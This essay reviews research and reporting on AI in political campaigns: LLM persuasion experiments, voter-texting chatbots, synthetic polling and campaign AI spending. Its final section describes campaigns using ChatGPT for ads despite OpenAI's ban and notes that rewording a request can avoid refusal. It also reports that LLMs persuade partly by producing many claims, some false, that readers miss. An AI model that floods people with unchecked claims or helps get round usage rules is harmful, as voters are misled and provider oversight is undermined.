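In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, members of the same group (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs in typed arguments against elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The LLMs beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. When the researchers limited an LLM to the debaters' pace and reply length, its lead over a coached group of debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54.

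This partly confirms the argument about time, though in a way Sanders and Schneier did not foresee. They valued the chatbot because its time costs little, but its ability to write a great deal very fast also makes it persuasive. This weakens their hope for reflective conversation, since a voter who receives dozens of claims in a few minutes can hardly weigh them all. Participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false.

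### Does it help to know the voter?

In 2023 Sanders and Schneier called the evidence for microtargeting "mixed at best," but thought it reasonable to expect that AI would make it work more consistently. So far it mostly has not. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive overall when they were tailored using data about each reader. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave LLMs people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, ideology and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, about a seventh of what conversation added over a written message. However, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched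 to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones.

Simon and Altay think people have overestimated AI's effect on elections, partly because AI microtargeting has had limited effectiveness and limited use. The experiments support them on effectiveness, with two reservations. First, any conversation is already somewhat personal because the voter chooses what to ask, so data collected beforehand may add little. Second, the British researchers assigned each participant an issue, then tested whether the LLM was more persuasive when given information about that person. Campaigns also use microtargeting to choose which issue each household hears about. The experiments did not test whether that wins votes, though Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2023 that some studies show it can persuade people.

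### From opinions to votes

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to a real election. Before the 2024 presidential vote, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him, according to Polskie Radio. These shifts are small, but about four times as large as video ads produced in earlier experiments. The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, according to Scientific American, and found shifts of up to 10 points.

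According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author, said that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote. Figures in the study's supplement suggest a smaller effect for a campaign to plan around. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to one supporting his opponent, Pierre Poilievre. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, which pushed people in opposite directions. Compared with participants' own earlier answers, the Carney chatbot gained him 5 points, and the Poilievre chatbot gained its candidate 7 when it was free to use facts. The equivalent gains in the United States were about 2 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

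These results all come from survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instead measured whether people signed a real petition after talking with an LLM. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the LLM that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that chatbots may be more useful to campaigns for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents. But voting can take much longer than signing a petition, so the effect may not carry over to turnout.

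The effects also fade. In the debater study, the LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. It was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. A chatbot conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect by November, though one in the last week before the election might keep most of its effect.

The greatest difficulty is getting people to talk to the chatbot at all. Researchers pay their participants, and Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In Wisconsin, where voters were not paid, 1.1 million texts drew replies from 10,000 people. If all of them had held a full conversation and moved as much as the Americans in Lin's experiment, by about 2 points, Taylor would have gained 200 votes. At the Canadian rates, she would have gained 500 to 700. Even these figures are probably too high, since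 many people who reply send only a message or two. Taylor won easily, so the result cannot show whether the chatbot helped. To find out, a campaign would have to leave a random group of voters untexted and compare the two groups afterwards. Defend Our Courts reported only how many people it texted and how many replied.

Campaigns are buying the technology without such a test. Javaid reported in July 2026 that Convos, which helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, had worked on 10 campaigns the year before and was about halfway to its goal of more than 100. Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one per hundred texts. Its clients preferred not to be named, partly because they did not know how voters would react.

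### Listening instead of broadcasting

By 2025 Sanders and Schneier were more interested in AI-assisted listening than in chatbots that speak for candidates. AI-assisted listening means using AI to collect and summarize many voters' views so that a candidate or government can respond. In their Time essay, they complained that candidates treat AI as "just another broadcast technology." Their example was Mark Sewards, a British member of Parliament who had released an AI avatar of himself to his constituents. They thought he meant well but called the avatar vacuous, and it drew widespread scorn.

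Schneier and Sanders would rather see candidates use tools such as Pol.is. People on Pol.is write short statements and vote on whether they agree with other people's, but cannot reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that different groups support. Taiwan has used it for about a decade in a public consultation program called vTaiwan. They wrote that such tools can "radically improve trust in government," but they offered no measurements, and there is less evidence that AI helps candidates listen to voters than that it helps persuade them. They also pointed to Washington, D.C., where the mayor's office was working with MIT and Stanford labs to gather residents' views on the city's AI policy.

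Listening and persuading are harder to separate than this preference implies. The companies that sell campaign chatbots also describe them as a way to listen, and the chatbots do record what each voter cares about, but campaigns then use the answers to shape later messages. The important distinction is whether voters' answers can change a candidate's policies or only how the candidate sells them. Anno's 2024 campaign meets the stricter standard of changing policies, because he used hundreds of public comments to revise his platform.

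Anno has since taken the idea into parliament, winning a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025 as the founder of a new party, Team Mirai. The party spent its public funding on engineers, who built tools that show how it spends its money and make bills easier to follow. In November 2025 Schneier and Sanders wrote that the party had yet to prove it could elect a second member. It won 11 seats in the lower-house election of February 2026. That is far better evidence of popularity than fifth place in Tokyo, although voters may have liked the party's policies or its newness more than its software.

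## AI tools inside the campaign

Sanders and Schneier's main claim about 2024 is that campaigns used AI widely for work voters rarely see, such as drafting emails and researching donors. There is good evidence that campaigns use AI this way, but it is much harder to say whether this changed an election result, because campaigns seldom publish what their tools achieve.

The best evidence of wide use comes from surveys of political consultants. *AI and the Future of American Politics* cites one by the American Association of Political Consultants, in which a majority of members' firms already used AI regularly and more than 40 percent of members expected it to "fundamentally transform" their profession. In the association's 2026 survey, 57 percent of consultants said they used AI daily, mostly for internal tasks, up from 34 percent a year earlier. The Washington Post reported the 2026 figures,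 and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes its article. Neither survey gives a figure for 2024, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how common AI was that year.

### Translation, fundraising, ads and research

Politicians use AI to translate speeches and recordings of meetings. In *The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, Sanders and Schneier call translation one of AI's most impressive and beneficial uses. Their examples are local governments in Japan and California, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Eric Adams, then mayor of New York. These examples mix governing with campaigning, and Sanders and Schneier give no evidence that translation won anyone votes. But it helps voters who could not otherwise follow a speech, however they vote. Voters can also translate speeches themselves with Google's free service, which added 110 languages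 in the summer of 2024. The main risk is that a campaign with no speaker of the language cannot check the translation.

Fundraising is the only one of these tasks for which they give a number. Tech for Campaigns, a progressive group that provides digital services to campaigns, says AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals in the 2024 election cycle by one-third. The group also markets such tools, so it has a reason to publish a good figure. The figure covers only drafting time, not whether the appeals raised more money.

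Sanders and Schneier doubt that recipients can tell an annoying appeal written by AI from one written by a person, but they expect recipients to notice how many they receive. If drafting costs almost nothing, state representatives and school board members can text as often as Senate candidates do. Each campaign may gain from sending more, even if together they wear out donors.

In ad production, a campaign similarly supplies the basic message, and the software produces many versions with different wording or pictures. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, said it was going "all in" on AI to make hundreds of variants automatically for each client, and the progressive companies Chorus AI and BattlegroundAI sell tools that generate ads for social media. The campaign can then test the versions against each other and keep the ones that bring in the most clicks or donations. The experiments on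 tailored messages suggest that matching a version to each reader adds little persuasion, so most of the gain probably comes from cheaper production and faster testing. The $137 million that researchers counted for AI-made ads would include little of this work, because they looked for visible signs of AI, which rewritten text doesn't show.

DonorAtlas automates the collection of data on potential donors, which helps fundraisers decide whom to call and how much to ask for. RivalMind AI automatically compiles dossiers on candidates, which campaigns use to attack opponents and prepare for attacks on themselves. Errors in a dossier are more serious than errors in a donor's profile, which waste a phone call, because an invented fact could end up in an ad. A person therefore has to check the dossier, which uses up some of the time saved.

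### Messages from friends

The most original use Sanders and Schneier discuss is relational organizing, in which supporters persuade and mobilize people they already know. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign pioneered it online. At the time, Facebook users were mostly connected to classmates, neighbors and colleagues, so a supporter could easily reach people who would listen. TikTok and YouTube have since grown at Facebook's expense, and they mostly show users videos by strangers.

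In their November 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI could restore some of what organizers lost. A campaign would persuade a supporter to ask the AI assistant on her phone to write to one friend or a hundred. The assistant could read her past emails and texts with each of them and mention a shared experience or an earlier campaign. The messages might sound as if she had written them all herself. Schneier and Sanders also note that no votes would change if her assistant ended up persuading only her friend's assistant.

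Groups across the political spectrum, including the nonpartisan Turnout Nation and the right-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, have found that relational organizing raises turnout. In those cases, though, people contacted their friends themselves. A personal message is persuasive partly because someone made the effort to write it, and a friend who learns that software wrote a hundred of them may take it less seriously than an ordinary campaign text. The assistant would also be reading the friends' messages without their agreement. Schneier and Sanders wrote only that some candidates "may even" try this in 2026, so for now it is a proposal without results.

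### Synthetic voters

Sanders has tested one campaign use of AI himself. As fewer people answer surveys, polls become slower and more expensive, so some pollsters hope to supplement them with synthetic voters, which are AI simulations of how real voters would answer. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) used GPT-3.5, an LLM that then powered ChatGPT, to simulate Americans answering questions from a real survey.

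In each prompt, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write a one-paragraph letter to the editor from the perspective of a person of a given gender, age range, race and political ideology. Before the letter, it had to give that person's position as a number on the survey's scale. In early trials it sometimes reversed the scale, giving the same opinion a 1 in one answer and a 5 in another. The researchers fixed this by stating what the lowest and highest numbers meant. They revised the prompt by reading GPT-3.5's answers, without consulting the human data, so they were not tuning the prompt to the results they hoped to match.

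The researchers combined five ideological groups, four age groups, two genders and two racial categories into 80 kinds of person. They collected 100 answers for each kind on each of seven questions, or 56,000 answers in all, for about $18. They estimated that a human survey of that size would cost at least 1,000 times as much.

They compared the answers with the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an annual online survey of about 60,000 Americans. To make the test harder, they picked questions on which age and gender mattered a fair amount and ideology mattered less than usual. These are the results by ideological group for six of the questions. The correlation measures how closely the pattern of opinion across groups matched the human survey, and the error is how far the simulated averages were from the human ones, as a percentage.

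| Question | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban abortion in all circumstances | 98% | 6% |
| Approve of the Supreme Court | 97% | about 10% or less |
| Feel safe around the police | 93% | 38% |
| Check records of gun buyers under 21 | 91% | 29% |
| Produce more fossil fuel | 86% | 23% |
| Let states import prescription drugs | 67% | 31% |

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because each compares only five groups. Suppose real support for a policy, from the most liberal group to the most conservative, were 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 percent, and the simulation gave 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The correlation would be 98 percent, even though the simulation would be off by 30 points at both ends. Something similar happened with the police question, where GPT-3.5 correctly had conservatives feeling safer than liberals but exaggerated how unsafe liberals feel. The abortion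 and Supreme Court results are better evidence because their errors were small too.

GPT-3.5 did much worse at predicting differences within ideological groups. It failed to predict that older people feel considerably safer around the police than younger people do, and that younger people are more opposed to producing fossil fuel. It also failed to predict that women were more likely than men to oppose drug imports, and it predicted a much larger gap between men and women on abortion than the survey found. It did get the small racial difference on the police about right.

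The seventh question was whether the United States should stay out of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, five months before the invasion. In the human survey, Americans of every ideology largely supported involvement. GPT-3.5 predicted much less support overall and strong opposition from very liberal people. The researchers thought its predictions carried over the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the invasion of Iraq.

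These failures matter a great deal to a campaign. It already knows that liberals and conservatives disagree about abortion, and it pays a pollster to learn what it can't guess, such as whether older women in the district differ from younger ones or how last week's news changed people's minds. Sanders and colleagues were more optimistic, and thought that getting ideology right might be enough for many purposes, since voting records often show how an area leans. They did not propose to replace human opinion in elections or policy decisions, but they pointed out that campaigns already rely on focus groups of a few dozen people from a single shopping mall.

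GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and newer LLMs may not make the same mistakes. The researchers suggested letting an LLM search the web, which chatbots now routinely do, so a current one would at least have information about the invasion. But web search makes a fair test harder to design, because an LLM that can find last week's polls may simply repeat them. That would look like accurate simulation but be useless on a question that nobody has polled. Companies also revise their LLMs. Sanders and colleagues got consistent answers between April and August 2023, but they cite a warning from Bisbee and colleagues that results could change whenever OpenAI altered the model. The subtitle of the Bisbee paper, *How Internet-Trained LLMs Exaggerate Our Differences*, also describes the result on the police question.

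Campaigns have become interested in synthetic voters. *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* (Hendrix, August 2026) described focus groups of synthetic voters as a technique that campaigns might try that year. At a Harvard event the next month, the Democratic strategist Doug Sosnik and the Republican Sara Fagen expected pollsters to test messages on synthetic voters, particularly to stand in for people who avoid politics or are hard to reach by phone (Pazzanese 2026, *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure*). Those people would be the hardest to simulate with confidence, because pollsters have few real answers from them to check the simulated ones against. After the midterms, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026) still described AI's reliability and effectiveness in elections, including in measuring public opinion, as unsettled.

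### Two forecasts from October 2025

In Time, Sanders and Schneier gave several reasons for expecting Republicans to do most of the AI campaigning in 2026. The Trump White House was already posting AI-made memes and pressing AI companies to drop what it called "woke" values, and Elon Musk had shaped his company's Grok models to suit his own politics. If AI delivered even some of the improvements in messaging, persuasion and strategy that its promoters promised, they wrote, one side could gain a "systematic advantage."

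Six days later, in The American Prospect, they described an investment gap in the other direction. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, said it had invested $50 million since 2017. Startup Caucus, a Republican counterpart, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. The 1,000-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference in AI investment, because Higher Ground Labs had several more years to invest and put only part of its money into AI. The ratio also leaves out established Republican firms, such as Push Digital, that were building their own tools.

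The two forecasts can both be right if Republicans are quicker to use AI in public while Democrats build more specialized tools. A party can post memes without having its own startups, and anyone can buy a ChatGPT subscription. But the Republican advantage forecast in Time was supposed to come from personalized messaging, persuasion and strategy, which are largely what the Democratic startups sell. If the tools work, Democrats' larger investment should have reduced or reversed that advantage. Sanders and Schneier did not reconcile the two essays.

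The Time forecast proved right in 2026 for the most visible use of AI, as Republicans accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the known spending on AI-made ads. In April, Bobic and Larreal (2026) reported in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* that some Democrats were urging their party to use AI content in its messaging because the party had been slow to adapt to social media. Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Meta executive, described the same argument on the left to the Washington Post: "If the right is using it, why aren't we?"

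### What campaigns reported paying

The parties are much more alike in their less visible uses of AI. *美國選戰擁抱 AI 工具 兩黨競總計投入千萬美元* (葉, 2026) summarizes, in Chinese, figures from federal campaign filings that the Guardian published in September 2026. Since 2024, at least 80 federal campaigns and committees had paid OpenAI a total of about $50,000, with Republicans slightly ahead. At least 65 candidates or committees paid for Anthropic's Claude in 2026. About twice as many of them were Democratic as Republican, though the largest customer was the Republican senator Tom Cotton. Musk's xAI received about $5,000, nearly all of it from the Republican side if Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2024 presidential campaign is counted as Republican. Only about 12 percent of the OpenAI and Anthropic customers paid both companies.

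Democrats and Republicans used different specialized tools. Daisychain, an AI texting service for Democrats, took in about $300,000 in the 2026 cycle, up from $50,000 in 2024. More than half came from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan. Republicans mainly used Campaign Nucleus, which has close ties to Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale and has received six-figure sums from the Republican National Committee and pro-Trump groups. Judging by the filings, AI was not predominantly a Republican tool, except in ads.

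By the same figures, 523 federal candidates and campaigns have spent at least $17 million on AI vendors since 2020. This total does not measure how fast generative AI spread. AmplifAI, which sells automated texting, received $4.7 million of it in the 2022 cycle, before ChatGPT existed, and campaigns have used AmplifAI less since. General chatbots cost so little that they barely affect the total. OpenAI's 80 campaign customers paid an average of about $600 each.

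Democrats later won both houses of Congress by wide margins. This doesn't refute the Time forecast of a Republican advantage, which was conditional on the tools working, or show that Democrats had better tools. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and a modest effect of AI in either direction would be undetectable in a swing that large.

### What the filings leave out

The Washington Post found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle, as had around 30 political action committees and parties. The 39 are a tiny share of the candidates running for all 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate. But most political consultants use AI every day, and consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many candidates use it.

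Much of the gap comes from how campaigns report their spending. A campaign lists the firms it pays, but generally not what those firms then buy. If it pays a consultant $20,000 for digital work and the consultant drafts the emails with ChatGPT, the filing lists only the consultant. Filings also don't show when staff use personal or free accounts, or the AI features in office software from Microsoft, Google or Adobe, which a campaign may have bought for other reasons. Federal campaigns reported paying only about $1,600 to the image generator Midjourney and $1,400 to ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, in a cycle when tens of millions of dollars went into AI-made ads. Most of that money bought airtime, and other products can make such ads, but someone also paid for production that these two totals don't include.

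Super PACs are outside groups that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate as long as they do not coordinate with the campaign. They file their own reports, so their AI spending never appears in the candidate's. Consultants expected campaigns to leave more AI-made material to these groups as the election approached, just as campaigns already do with negative ads. Harbath compared AI-made material to negative ads, noting that voters say they dislike both, but politicians keep using both because they think they work.

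Candidates also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. In a Pew survey from September 2025, more than 70 percent of people said they would think less of a candidate who used AI to write speeches. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the Post that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a New York Times article from late October 2026, which reported that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted AI tools, although many candidates had not spoken publicly about it. This supports Sanders and Schneier's view that campaigns use AI largely in secret. It also means the party comparisons above could be misleading if one party's candidates leave more of the work to consultants than the other's do.

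### Why company bans had little effect

OpenAI prohibits candidates from using its products to generate ads, and it automatically rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates before the 2024 election. Sanders and Schneier still judged its enforcement ineffective because political use was widespread. In 2025 they added that anyone a company turns away can switch to a free model.

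The Post's reporting in 2026 mostly supports them. Two candidates stated in official filings that they had used their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising, which the rules forbid. In late July and early August, the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran, and got several. When the Post repeated the request in early September, ChatGPT refused. ChatGPT also wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

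Wilson pointed out that a campaign is allowed to use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting it. Better enforcement would not remove this difficulty, because a company that sees only the request often can't tell the two kinds of work apart. A staff member could ask for a clear, friendly summary of the policy in under 100 words and get most of a campaign post without mentioning an election.
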